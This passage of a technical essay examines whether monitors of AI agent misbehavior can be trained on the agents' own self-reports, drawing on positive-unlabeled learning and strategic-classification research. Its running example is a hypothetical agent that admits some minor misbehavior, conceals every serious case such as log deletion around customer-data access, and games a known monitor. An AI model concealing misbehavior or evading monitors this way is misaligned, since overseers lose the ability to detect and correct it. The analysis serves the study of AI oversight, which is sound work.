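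Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many pairs of propensity and class probability fit the same PU data. One pair sets the propensity e(x) to 1 and treats every unreported case as negative. They also prove that the weaker assumptions that determine c under SCAR, such as a purely positive region or irreducibility, don't determine e(x) when it can vary freely. In the earlier example of uploads that are never legitimate, 50 runs with an upload and no report would show that the agent conceals uploads, but not how often it conceals anything else.

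Gerych and colleagues propose two sets of assumptions, either of which is enough to determine e(x). In the first, a case's features determine with certainty whether it is positive. In the second, every case in some region of the feature space is positive, and e(x) follows a simple formula that rises with the probability of being positive. Both sets require e(x) to be above zero for every positive case. Under the first set, a kind of run that never receives a report must therefore be innocent, so builders who adopt it would be assuming the second world.

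### How much misbehavior could there be?

Without any assumption about e(x), the builders can only put bounds on the amount of misbehavior. For every kind of run,

Pr(s = 1 | x) ≤ Pr(y = 1 | x) ≤ 1

The lower bound holds because every report is true. Any value p between the bounds is possible, since an agent with e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x)/p would produce the observed reports. The share of misbehaving runs is therefore between 0% and 100% in the group with the visible feature and between 4.4% and 100% among the others. Overall, α is between 4% and 100%. With representative reports, SCAR had capped α at 50%, because a single reporting rate had to fit both groups.

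A minimum reporting rate would lower the ceiling on α. If the builders could be sure that the agent reports at least 20% of every kind of misbehavior, α could be at most 4%/0.2, or 20%. But the minimum has to hold for serious cases too, and the builders can learn little about that from an absence of reports. An agent with a 1% chance of reporting each of the 200 serious cases would still have a 13% chance of reporting none. At the 95% confidence level, seeing no reports in 1,000 runs is compatible with a report rate of up to about 0.3%. If the agent admits only 1% of its serious misbehavior, such misbehavior could occur in up to 30% of these runs.

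### The price of a low reporting rate

When the agent reports a few serious cases instead of none, the builders can in principle make up for it with more data. Mansouri and Ben-David calculate how much they need under SAR. Their theorem doesn't require α, but it assumes that the features settle whether a run contains misbehavior and that some rule in the learner's class makes no errors. The learner looks only at rules that flag every reported run, and of these it picks the one that flags the fewest runs overall. To bring its error rate below ε, it needs a number of reports on the order of

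d / (r · ε)

leaving aside logarithmic factors and a term for how confident the builders want to be.

The first quantity, d, is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into positive and negative in every possible way. Rules that put a threshold on a single score have d = 1, while large neural networks have a very high d. Because ε is in the denominator, halving the acceptable error doubles the number of reports needed.

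The weight ratio r measures how badly the reports underrepresent some part of the misbehavior. Each set of runs has a ratio, which is its share of the reports divided by its share of all misbehavior, and r is the smallest of these ratios. By the labeled-density formula, the ratio for runs with features x is e(x)/c, so if every possible set counts, r is the lowest reporting rate divided by the average rate. Under SCAR, r is 1, its highest possible value.

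To see why r and ε appear as a product, suppose that two rules disagree about a set of runs containing a share ε of all misbehavior. The learner can reject the rule that leaves this set unflagged only if a report falls inside it. Each report does so with probability at least r · ε, so it takes up to about 1/(r · ε) reports for one to land there. The factor d appears because the reports have to hit many such sets at once. If no report lands in a set, the learner chooses the rule that flags fewer runs, so it treats the unreported runs in that set as free of misbehavior.

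Now suppose that the 400 reports include ten of the 200 serious cases. The reporting rate for serious cases is 5%, c is still 0.4, and r is 0.05/0.4, or 1/8. If 400 representative reports would have been enough, the builders now need about 3,200, which takes 80,000 runs. If only one of the 400 reports concerns a serious case, r is 1/80, and they need about 32,000 reports from 800,000 runs. The requirement grows without limit as r approaches zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee at r = 0.

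Collecting more silent runs doesn't reduce the number of reports needed. The theorem requires on the order of d/ε unlabeled runs, whatever the value of r. A different algorithm wouldn't need far fewer reports in general, because Mansouri and Ben-David prove a nearly matching lower bound. For any learner and any class with d of at least 2, some distribution of runs and reports requires at least about d/(r · ε) reports.

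Coudray, Keribin and colleagues had earlier proved bounds under SAR, also with a nearly matching lower bound, in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022). According to Mansouri and Ben-David, earlier work of this kind assumes α is known but also covers cases where no rule is perfect. Such cases are more realistic for agent runs, because two similar records may differ in whether the agent did anything wrong.

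### Can reported cases stand in for hidden ones?

The theorem leaves one way to learn about cases that the agent never reports, because it takes r only over sets of runs on which two rules in the learner's class disagree.

Suppose an agent often deletes log entries after both serious and minor misbehavior, and every rule in the class uses only traces like this and ignores database access. Any two rules that disagree will then do so on both serious and minor cases. If each combination of traces is equally common in serious and minor cases, its share of the reports equals its share of all misbehavior. Then r is 1, even though the agent reports no serious cases, and a monitor trained on the minor cases will also catch the serious ones.

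This fails if the class contains both the rule "flag runs with deleted log entries" and the rule "flag runs with deleted log entries unless the agent had access to the customer database." The two rules disagree only about runs with the visible feature, where r is zero because there are no reports. Both fit all 400 reports, but the second flags fewer runs, so the learner selects it and the monitor misses every serious case. A large neural network can represent both rules. The builders can exclude the second rule in advance, but they can't use the reports to check that choice, because the reports would be the same if deleting logs were routine database maintenance and the second rule were correct.

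Mansouri and Ben-David also study what they call positive covariate shift, where the reports come from a different mix of runs than the one the monitor will judge. This could happen if developers collected reports in a test environment and then used the monitor on real work. The same rule separates misbehaving runs from innocent ones in both settings, but some reports may concern kinds of runs that never occur in real work.

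Here a high r isn't enough. Mansouri and Ben-David construct a problem in which there are only two candidate rules, r is at least 1/2, and at least half of the runs contain misbehavior. The learner has to work out whether some unlabeled runs come from a region the reports cover or from an innocent region next to it. It can't tell when the number of possible runs is large and no run appears twice in the data, so the amount of data it needs grows with the square root of the number of possible runs.

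Learning is possible if similar runs belong to the same class. Suppose each run is described by k features, each scaled from 0 to 1, that runs closer together than some margin γ are either all misbehaving or all innocent, and that the best rule respects this margin. The learner divides the feature space into boxes with sides of γ/√k, so that no two runs in a box are further apart than γ. It discards reports from boxes that contain no unlabeled runs. Among the rules that flag all the remaining reports, it then picks the one that flags the fewest runs overall.

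A single report is now enough to classify every run in its box. If copying 50 customer records leaves almost the same trace as copying five, and the agent admits only the smaller thefts, those admissions are also evidence about the larger ones. But the number of reports needed rises to the order of d/(r² · ε), so an r of 1/8 multiplies it by 64 instead of eight. The number of unlabeled runs needed rises much faster, because the sample must include runs from every box that holds an appreciable share of the misbehavior, and there are (√k/γ)^k boxes. With a margin of 0.1, two features make 200 boxes and ten features make 10¹⁵. Mansouri and Ben-David note that unlabeled data are often plentiful, but they also prove that some exponential growth with the number of features is unavoidable in this setting.

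Even then, reported cases can substitute only for hidden cases in the same box. The theorem's r is measured inside each box, so if two rules disagree about misbehavior in a box, some reports have to come from that box. If database access is one of the k features, the serious cases in the running example lie in boxes of their own. None of those boxes contains a report, so r is again zero unless all the candidate rules agree about the runs inside them.

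## Can the bias be corrected from the same data?

The proposed corrections replace SCAR with weaker assumptions about which cases an agent reports. They can help when the agent reports some kinds of misbehavior less often than others. If it never reports one kind, none can recover it from a single dataset of reports and silent runs. One method can recover it with a second set of runs, but only under strict conditions.

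### Giving some reports more weight

Bekker and colleagues first assume that builders know the propensity e(x) of every reported run. If an agent reports a certain kind of misbehavior a quarter of the time, each report represents four cases, three of them among the runs with no report. Each report therefore counts as 1/e(x) positives and 1 − 1/e(x) negatives, which is the SCAR counting rule with e(x) in place of c.

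To see why it works, take one misbehaving run. Let δ₁ be the penalty for the monitor's verdict if the run counts as misbehaving, and δ₀ the penalty if it counts as innocent. With probability e the run has a report and contributes (1/e)δ₁ + (1 − 1/e)δ₀. Otherwise it contributes δ₀. On average this gives

e · [(1/e)δ₁ + (1 − 1/e)δ₀] + (1 − e) · δ₀ = δ₁

which is the correct penalty. The calculation divides by e, so it requires e to be above zero. A run with e = 0 never has a report and always contributes δ₀, as if it were innocent.

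In the running example, the true propensity is 0.5 for minor cases and 0 for serious ones. The 400 reports count as 800 positives and −400 innocent cases. Subtracting those 400 from the 8,600 silent runs without the visible feature leaves 8,200 innocent runs. The 800 and the 8,200 are both correct. None of the 1,000 runs with the feature has a report to weight, so all of them count as innocent.

Choosing a different weight doesn't help. If the builders use an estimate ê instead of the true e, each misbehaving run counts on average as e/ê positives. With e = 0.5 and ê = 0.4, each run counts as 1.25 positives, so 800 minor cases become the 1,000 that the SCAR correction produced. With e = 0, the ratio is zero for any ê.

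When the propensity is just above zero, the correction is possible in theory but unreliable in practice. If the agent had a 1% chance of reporting each of its 200 serious cases, the builders would expect two reports and would count each as 100 cases. Their estimate would be right on average, but it would have a 13% chance of being zero and a 14% chance of being 400 or more. Bekker and colleagues give an error bound for their method that depends on the number of runs and the largest possible penalty but not on the propensity. For 10,000 runs and penalties of at most 1, the error should be below 1.4 percentage points with 95% probability. That bound is too low when the propensity is small. In this example, the estimated share of misbehaving runs would be that close to the truth only about 70% of the time.

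### Estimating the reporting rates

Builders rarely know e(x). To estimate it, Bekker and colleagues assume it depends on only some of the features, and that the builders know which ones. Suppose an agent's chance of reporting misbehavior depends only on which software tool it was using, while its chance of misbehaving depends on everything in the record. SCAR then holds among runs that used the same tool, so the builders can split the data by tool and apply a SCAR method to each part.

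Each part needs its own estimate of c. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, note that these estimates are possible if every part contains some type of case that is always positive. In their example, a web page with a "buy" button is always commercial, whatever else influenced the person who labeled the pages.

Splitting the data becomes impractical when many features affect reporting, so they propose an algorithm called SAR-EM. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and retraining on the guesses:

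1. Given the current estimates f(x) of the chance of misbehavior and e(x) of the propensity, calculate the chance that each silent run hides misbehavior, which is f(1 − e)/(1 − fe).
2. Retrain the classifier f, using these chances as weights for the silent runs in the same way as Elkan and Noto.
3. Retrain the propensity model to predict which runs have reports, weighting each run by its chance of being positive.

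For the runs without the visible feature, the correct values are f = 8.9% and e = 0.5. Step 1 then gives 4.7%, which matches the 400 hidden cases among 8,600 silent runs. But setting e to 1 everywhere and f to the report rate fits the data just as well. Bekker and Davis lower the estimated propensities slightly in every round to steer the algorithm away from that solution.

This doesn't help with the serious cases. The algorithm starts from a classifier trained to predict reports, which gives f = 0 for runs with the visible feature. Step 1 then returns zero for any value of e, and step 2 trains the classifier to predict zero again, so more rounds don't change anything.

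Bekker and colleagues tested a later version of the method on eight datasets and found that it predicted better than methods that assume SCAR. Those methods sometimes did worse even than treating every unlabeled case as negative. They are designed to predict the right number of positives, so when they predict them in the wrong region, they produce false alarms as well as missed cases, as happened in the running example. The tests favored the new method, because the researchers specified which features affected labeling and every positive had at least a 20% chance of being labeled.

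In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt propensity weighting to deep neural networks. They train one network to distinguish labeled cases from unlabeled ones and use its output as ê. Each report gets a weight of 1/ê divided by the sum of 1/ê over all reports, so the weights add up to one. Multiplying by a known class prior α gives the total amount of misbehavior. If every ê is too low by the same factor, the error cancels.

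A network trained this way estimates the chance of a report, which is e(x) times the chance of misbehavior. This equals e(x) only if the features identify the positive cases with certainty. That is roughly true of pictures of vehicles and animals but not of the running example. Suppose that ten of the 400 reports concern serious cases. The report rate is 1% for runs with the visible feature and 4.3% for the others. Weighting each report by the inverse of its rate gives an estimate that serious cases make up 10% of all misbehavior. This is closer to the true figure of 20% than their 2.5% share of the reports, but still too low.

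If no report concerns a serious case, fixing the total makes the estimate worse. The method assigns all of the misbehavior implied by α = 10% to runs without the visible feature, so it finds 1,000 minor cases instead of 800.

In one test on vehicle pictures, 72% of the labels were for one of the four vehicle types and 3% were for another. PUe raised the accuracy of an existing method in this test from 84.5% to 87.0%. Gains were generally about 1% to 5%, and they shrank when some types had very few labels.

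### Modeling misbehavior and reporting together

Another approach is to assume a mathematical form for both unknowns. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, assume that the chance of misbehavior and the propensity are both S-shaped (logistic) functions of a weighted sum of the features. They fit the product of the two to the observed reports.

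Swapping the two functions leaves the product unchanged, so the data can't show which one is the propensity. In their theory, the researchers assume that the function for the true class has the larger coefficients, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify this in practice. Their algorithm, JERM, instead looks for silent cases that are probably positive. For each labeled case, it picks the nearest silent case, called a spy. It then adds any other silent case that looks more suspicious than the least suspicious spy. It estimates the propensity from these cases and the labeled ones, re-estimates the chance of being positive, and repeats.

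A logistic function never reaches zero, so the model assumes that the agent has some chance of reporting every kind of misbehavior. The algorithm would also have trouble finding a kind that the agent never reports. In the running example, the nearest neighbors of the 400 minor cases are silent runs without the visible feature, so no serious case becomes a spy.

On 20 datasets, JERM usually beat the naive method by a clear margin and performed about as well as its closest competitor. In these tests, the propensity was either constant or higher for more clearly positive cases, so the tests don't cover an agent that hides the cases that look most suspicious.

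Economists face a similar problem when official records contain only the violations that inspectors found. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) uses one equation for whether a violation occurs and another for whether it is detected. The chance that a violation appears in the records is again the chance that it occurs multiplied by the chance that it is detected if it occurs. Feinstein's publications also include a study of violations and inspections at US nuclear power plants.

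To separate the equations without relying entirely on their assumed form, researchers need a variable that affects detection but not the violation. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. An inspector's experience might provide one, if plants don't know in advance who is coming. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) shows that in a related two-equation model, no amount of data determines the parameters if both equations share a single yes-or-no variable and neither has one of its own. It also notes that in a standard selection model, variables with many possible values can make up for the lack of an exclusion restriction, but only because of the assumed shape of the curves. *A Distribution Regression Approach to Censored Selection Models* (2025) finds that the data only narrow down some parameters of a selection model until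 the researcher adds an exclusion restriction.

An AI agent's builders could randomly vary how they ask about misbehavior after each run. If the agent didn't anticipate the wording, the wording can't have affected what it did. Suppose that a neutral question produces reports on 4% of runs and a more pointed one on 6%. The builders learn that α, the share of runs with misbehavior, is at least 6% and that the agent reports 1.5 times as often when asked the pointed question. But the results fit an α of 10% with reporting rates of 40% and 60%, and also an α of 20% with rates of 20% and 30%. The builders can choose between such values only by relying on the assumed form of the equations. If neither question ever gets the agent to admit a serious case, the report rate for runs with the visible feature is zero under both, and the builders learn nothing about those runs.

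### Splitting reports into subtypes

PULSNAR, the clustering algorithm by Kumar and Lambert, estimates the amount of hidden misbehavior without estimating e(x) for each run. It builds on a simpler method for data that satisfy SCAR. That method scales up the distribution of labeled cases until it touches the distribution of unlabeled ones. Scaling further would imply more positives than cases at the point of contact, so the scale at which the distributions touch gives an upper limit on the number of hidden positives.

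Selective labeling can make this limit much too low. In one of their tests, Kumar and Lambert labeled 400 cases from each of five subtypes and hid about 1,200 more positives among 6,000 unlabeled cases. Of these hidden positives, 39 came from the rarest subtype and 619 from the most common. If the subtypes were easy to tell apart, the simple method would stop scaling after using up the 39 cases from the rarest one. It would estimate 39 for every subtype, or about 200 in total instead of about 1,200.

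PULSNAR avoids this by grouping the labeled cases according to the features that best distinguish them from unlabeled ones. It applies the simple method to each group separately and adds up the results, so SCAR has to hold only within each group. On synthetic data and six real datasets with selective labeling, PULSNAR's estimates were close to the true values, while the competing methods were wrong for at least some shares of hidden positives.

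Every subtype in the synthetic tests had 400 labeled cases, so the tests don't cover a subtype with no labeled cases, which PULSNAR would miss. Kumar and Lambert also warn that users have to know beforehand whether SCAR holds, because their rule for choosing the number of groups always returns at least two.

### Testing whether the reports are representative

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) offers a statistical test for choosing between methods that assume random labeling (SCAR) and methods that allow for selective labeling. Correcting for a bias that isn't there can reduce accuracy and take longer. On a sample of CIFAR-10 images labeled at random, a SCAR method reached 81% accuracy, while a method that allowed for selective labeling reached 72% and took almost five times as long.

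The test checks whether the labeled positives have the same distribution of features as all positives, as they do under SCAR. It first has to guess which cases are positive:

1. Train a naive classifier to predict which cases have labels.
2. Use a known α to calculate how many positives there should be. Take all the labeled cases and add the highest-scoring unlabeled ones until the set is that large.
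3. Draw artificial labels at random from this set many times (300 in the experiments), and measure how far each draw differs from the whole set.
4. Reject SCAR if the real labels differ more than about 95% of the artificial ones do.

The version the researchers recommend compares the features one at a time using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. On real data that satisfied SCAR, it kept false rejections within the intended 5%. When labeling depended strongly on one feature, it correctly rejected SCAR in 95% of trials on one dataset but in 57% on CIFAR-10. Overestimating α often led to false rejections.

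The running example shows a more serious weakness. With α = 10%, the test needs 1,000 positives, so it adds 600 silent runs to the 400 reports as assumed positives. The naive classifier scores runs without the visible feature at 4.4% and runs with it at 0%, so all 600 added runs lack the feature. The 400 reports lack it too, so the test finds no difference on that feature, even though the agent conceals every serious case.

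The cause is step 2, which assumes that the silent runs most similar to the reported ones are the most likely to contain misbehavior. Teisseyre and colleagues prove that this ranking is correct when SCAR holds, but SCAR is the assumption being tested. When reporting is selective, the ranking can be wrong, as it is here. The test can detect uneven reporting among the kinds of misbehavior that the agent sometimes admits, but passing it doesn't show that the agent admits every kind.

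### Learning what innocent runs look like

An agent may invent new ways to misbehave while its ordinary work stays much the same. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) uses this idea to detect positives that may look nothing like the labeled ones. The method requires an older set of cases in which some positives are labeled and a newer set with no labels.

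The method begins with ordinary PU learning on the older set, which gives each unlabeled case a probability of being innocent. Weighting the cases by these probabilities gives a substitute for a set of confirmed innocent cases. A second classifier then compares this substitute with the newer set and learns to flag whatever the innocent cases don't account for. In its basic form, the second step doesn't use the labeled positives.

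Suppose the older set comes from a test environment in which the agent committed only minor misbehavior and reported a fair sample of it. The builders learn from this set that 800 in every 9,000 innocent runs have the visible feature. They then collect the 10,000 runs of the running example and know that α is 10%, so 9,000 of the runs are innocent and 800 of those should have the feature. In fact, 1,000 runs in the new set have it. The method attributes the extra 200 to misbehavior, which is the correct number of serious cases, even though the agent reported none of them.

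This result holds only if the reports are representative of the misbehavior in the older set, the builders know the class prior in both sets, and innocent runs look the same in both. If the agent was already concealing serious misbehavior in the older set, the method fails. With the same mix of cases and reports as in the running example, PU learning would treat all 1,000 runs with the visible feature as innocent. The newer set would also contain 1,000 such runs, so the method would find no serious cases. A change in ordinary work causes the opposite error. If innocent tasks began to require the customer database in 1,000 runs instead of 800, the method would find 200 serious cases that don't exist.

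When the conditions held, the method worked well in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments. In one test with handwritten digits, the labeled positives were ones and threes, the positives to detect were fives and sevens, and the negatives were zeros and twos. The basic method misclassified 3.1% of the digits, compared with 30.9% for ordinary PU learning and 1.1% for a classifier trained on full labels. When the labeled positives were representative, however, ordinary PU learning did better than the new methods. On another digit task, its error rate was 5.5%, while theirs were at least 10%.

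A test on spam was harder because the legitimate emails had changed too. The older ones came mainly from the energy company Enron and the newer ones mostly from a university server. With equal shares of spam and legitimate mail in both sets, the basic method misclassified 25% of the newer emails, compared with about 40% for ordinary PU learning and 0.6% for training on full labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd present this as evidence that the approach tolerates some change in the innocent class, but the gap between 25% and 0.6% suggests that the change can still cause many errors.

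### Measuring performance without true labels

Concealed cases are also missing from the reports that builders use to test a finished monitor. A monitor that flags every minor case and nothing else has a recall (true positive rate) of 100% on the reports, but its real recall is 80% overall and 0% for serious cases.

Researchers often avoid this problem in experiments by using labels that builders wouldn't have. In a 2025 benchmark, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that many PU learning algorithms choose settings or decide when to stop training by using a separate validation set that includes confirmed negatives. This defeats the purpose of PU learning. They add that anyone who had confirmed negatives could use ordinary supervised techniques, which can greatly improve performance. Published results for methods tuned this way may therefore be better than a builder with only self-reports could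 achieve.

The benchmark recommends two substitutes that need only reports and silent runs. One of them, proxy accuracy, ranks monitors in the same order as

2α · (share of reports flagged) + (share of all runs not flagged) − α

Under SCAR, this expression equals the monitor's true accuracy on average. When the agent conceals its serious cases, it can favor a monitor that misses them:

| | Flags only the minor cases | Flags all misbehavior |
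|---|---|---|
| Recall on reported cases | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 80% | 100% |
| Recall on serious cases | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy estimated from reports | 102% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The builders would realize something was wrong if an estimate came out at 102%. But if each monitor also flagged 300 innocent runs, the estimates would be a plausible 99% and 97%, and the builders would still choose the monitor that misses every serious case.

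The other substitute, proxy AUC, is the chance that a monitor scores a random reported run above a random silent one. It doesn't require α, but it has the same weakness. In the running example, a monitor that ranks runs with the visible feature below all others has a proxy AUC of 0.55 but a true AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A monitor that ranks them above all others has a proxy AUC of 0.45 but a true AUROC of 0.56, so choosing by proxy AUC selects the worse monitor.

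## How do agents respond to the classifier, and when does reporting pay?

In the running example, the agent has so far reported half of its minor cases and none of its serious ones, whatever the monitor does. An agent that weighs consequences would consider what the monitor is likely to catch before deciding what to report. The monitor then influences the reports that its builders use to train the next version, and the propensity e(x) changes whenever the monitor does.

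### Gaming a published classifier

Students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a college admitted students on this basis, parents could buy piles of cheap books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that gives each case a verdict of 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Contestant knows f and has a case x, which it can change to y at a cost c(x, y). Its payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which the verdict on the altered case matches the true class of the original.

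Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant alters a case only when it can get the case accepted for less than 2. Suppose a college wants students from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. If the college sets the bar at 100, students from every family with more than 60 books get in, because the family will buy any books it still needs. If the college sets the bar at 140, it admits only the students it wanted, although families with fewer than 140 books have to buy more.

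Moving the threshold works here because the cost is separable, meaning it has the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best result Jury can achieve. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best result is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change improves, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

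An agent could game a monitor in the same way. If it knows that the monitor flags deleted log entries, it can misbehave without deleting any. Keeping the monitor secret may not prevent this, because Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer how it works from its verdicts.

Hiding the classifier from agents can even lead to more classification mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Agents with outdated information may change their features even when they gain nothing by it, which makes those features harder to interpret. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long agents remember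 old classifiers, so the factor is about ten when γ = 0.9.

In Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury learns from correctly labeled examples, and gaming affects only later cases. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) is closer to the case where agents stay silent, because its candidates decide whether to apply at all. They know that they must pass a screening classifier and then take a costly test, so the classifier affects who applies.

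### Leaving out the bad test score

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, study agents who can hide information but can't invent it. In their example, an American college asks applicants for an SAT score, an ACT score or both. An applicant who took both tests can withhold the worse score, and the college can't distinguish this person from someone who took only one test.

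Suppose that each score is either high or low. This gives eight kinds of applicant, which the example assumes are equally common:

| SAT | ACT | Chance that the college should accept |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90% |
| High | Low | 70% |
| Low | High | 30% |
| Low | Low | 10% |
| High | Not taken | 60% |
| Not taken | High | 60% |
| Low | Not taken | 20% |
| Not taken | Low | 20% |

If everyone sent every score, the college would accept each kind of applicant with a more than 50% chance of being suitable, and would be wrong about 25% of applicants. Once applicants know this rule, those with a low SAT and a high ACT send only the ACT score. The college accepts them, although only 30% are suitable, and its error rate rises to 30%.

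The college does best by rejecting anyone who sends only a high ACT score, which lowers the error rate to 27.5%. This hurts applicants who really took only the ACT, 60% of whom the college should have accepted. The college can still accept applicants who send only a high SAT score, because 70% of those hiding a low ACT score are suitable anyway.

Write x → x′ if an applicant with record x can present x′ by leaving something out. A classifier is truthful if f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x → x′, so that hiding a score never improves the verdict. Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that the college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers. This is a case of the revelation principle from economics. For any classifier f, define a new one that gives each applicant the best verdict available through hiding:

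f′(x) = max f(x′) over all x′ with x → x′

Every agent gets the same verdict from f′ as it would have got by gaming f. To see that f′ is truthful, suppose x₁ → x₂. Then x₁ can present anything x₂ can, because leaving out scores in two steps is the same as leaving them all out at once. The maximum for x₁ is therefore taken over a set that includes all of x₂'s options, so f′(x₁) ≥ f′(x₂).

This step requires the relation → to be transitive. Suppose instead that x₁ could pass as x₂, and x₂ as x₃, but x₁ couldn't pass as x₃. A college that wanted x₂ and x₃ but not x₁ could publish a rule that accepts only x₃ and let x₂ misreport. No truthful classifier could accept only those two, because if it accepted reports of x₂, x₁ could get in by reporting x₂.

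To find the best truthful classifier, Krishnaswamy and colleagues turn the problem into a minimum cut. Imagine a network of pipes from a source s to a sink t, with a node for each kind of applicant x:

- The pipe from s to x has a capacity equal to the share of all applicants who are of kind x and unsuitable.
- The pipe from x to t has a capacity equal to the share who are of kind x and suitable.
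- Whenever x → x′, a pipe of infinite capacity runs from x to x′.

The task is to stop all flow from s to t by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. The cut splits the nodes into two groups, and the college accepts the kinds on t's side. Accepting x means cutting the pipe from s to x, whose capacity is the share of applicants who are of kind x and unsuitable. Rejecting x means cutting the pipe from x to t, whose capacity is the share who are of kind x and suitable. To reject x while accepting x′, the college would have to cut a pipe of infinite capacity, so the solution is always truthful. In the example, the smallest cut has a capacity of 0.275, which is the 27.5% error rate.

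The method overfits when there are many features, so Krishnaswamy and colleagues also offer simpler ones. One is a form of logistic regression in which all feature values and weights are zero or positive. A missing feature counts as zero, so leaving one out can't raise the score. They tested their methods on four credit-approval datasets after deleting 20% of the feature values at random. On the Polish data, ordinary logistic regression with averages filled in for missing values was 78.3% accurate when applicants were honest. Its accuracy fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing, when applicants hid values that hurt their chances. The non-negative version was 77.3% accurate in both cases.

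### From hidden features to hidden labels

Withholding is a problem in this model only because some scores are missing for innocent reasons. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone with a missing score, and nobody would hide one. Developers who rely on self-reports can't penalize silence in the same way, because a run may be silent when there is nothing to report. In the running example, this is true of 9,000 of the 9,600 silent runs.

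The solution itself doesn't carry over to agents' self-reports. Applicants hide features when the college is judging them, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that the college has already trained its classifier on truthful examples with correct labels. They leave open what to do when the training data are responses to an earlier classifier. An AI agent's developers usually have the full record of a run, but the agent withholds the label, y. The pipe capacities are the shares of suitable and unsuitable cases of each kind, and the agent's silence hides those shares for runs with the visible feature.

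The definition of truthfulness still applies to reports. An agent that misbehaved can either confess or stay silent, while an innocent agent can only stay silent if all reports are true. To ensure that confessing never hurts an agent, a run with a confession must get a verdict at least as favorable as a silent run with the same record. Suppose the developers can only clear a run or penalize it. If they clear every silent run among the 1,000 with the visible feature, they must also clear the confessed ones, and all 200 serious cases go unpunished. Their other option is to penalize every silent run, including 800 innocent ones. To do better, they need penalties of different sizes and some evidence besides the agent's own report.

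### Labels from people who want an accurate result

Most research on gaming studies how agents manipulate their features. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys this work and sets aside misreported labels as a separate subject. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) starts from an example of such misreporting, in which a search company pays people to rate how well web pages match a query. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover might give the carmaker's site an unfairly low rating to push up pages about the big cat.

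In this model, each agent has its own view of the correct value at certain points. The learner asks the agents for these values and fits a function f to the answers by minimizing the average loss, a penalty for the distance between f and each answer. Each agent wants f to be close to the values it believes are correct, knows how the learner fits f, and may lie.

If each agent cares about a single point and the loss is the absolute distance, no group of agents can lie in a way that makes one member better off without making another worse off. The result holds for any convex class of functions, with a suitable rule for breaking ties. The simplest case is fitting one constant to everyone's answers, where the best fit is the median. If five agents' true values are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, the fit is 4. The agent at 6 would like a higher number, but claiming 100 leaves the median at 4, and claiming anything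 below 4 lowers it.

With squared distance, the best constant is the mean, so an agent can gain by exaggerating. If two agents have true values of 2 and 0, the mean is 1. By claiming 4, the first agent moves the mean to 2, the value it wants.

Even under the absolute loss, an agent that cares about several points can gain by misreporting. Suppose we fit a constant to the labels of two agents, whose true labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. The labels are tied, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0, which is wrong on two of the first agent's three points. If that agent reports its third label as 1, the fit becomes 1, which is wrong on only one of its points. Dekel and colleagues give a method that removes this incentive for constant functions, but its loss can be up to three times the minimum. They prove that no truthful method without payments can guarantee a smaller factor.

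*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) extends the positive result to weighted absolute losses and to fits with a convex penalty on complexity. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) prove that any truthful linear regression method can have at least twice the minimum squared loss, so agents can manipulate any method that stays close to ordinary least squares.

These results don't protect a monitor trained on self-reports, because Dekel and colleagues' agents want the function to be accurate on their own points. When each agent has one point, it can't gain even by refusing to answer, since the algorithm then fits everyone else's points. An agent hiding misbehavior wants the monitor to be wrong about its runs, which it achieves by staying silent. The median also works by limiting any one agent's influence, but here a single agent supplies all the labels.

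### A classifier that labels its own training data

Builders who are short of labels may be tempted to train the next monitor on new runs labeled by the current one. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies this practice in settings such as college admissions. Each year, applicants adapt to last year's classifier. The college adds them to its training data with the classifier's decisions as labels, along with a smaller number of cases labeled by people, and retrains.

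In one illustration, the college starts with four examples, two of them qualified. Four new applicants adapt to the classifier, and three of them become qualified. The classifier accepts all four, so all four enter the data labeled as qualified. People then label two more cases, one as qualified and one as unqualified. The share of examples labeled as qualified has risen from 50% to 70%, and the next classifier is more lenient.

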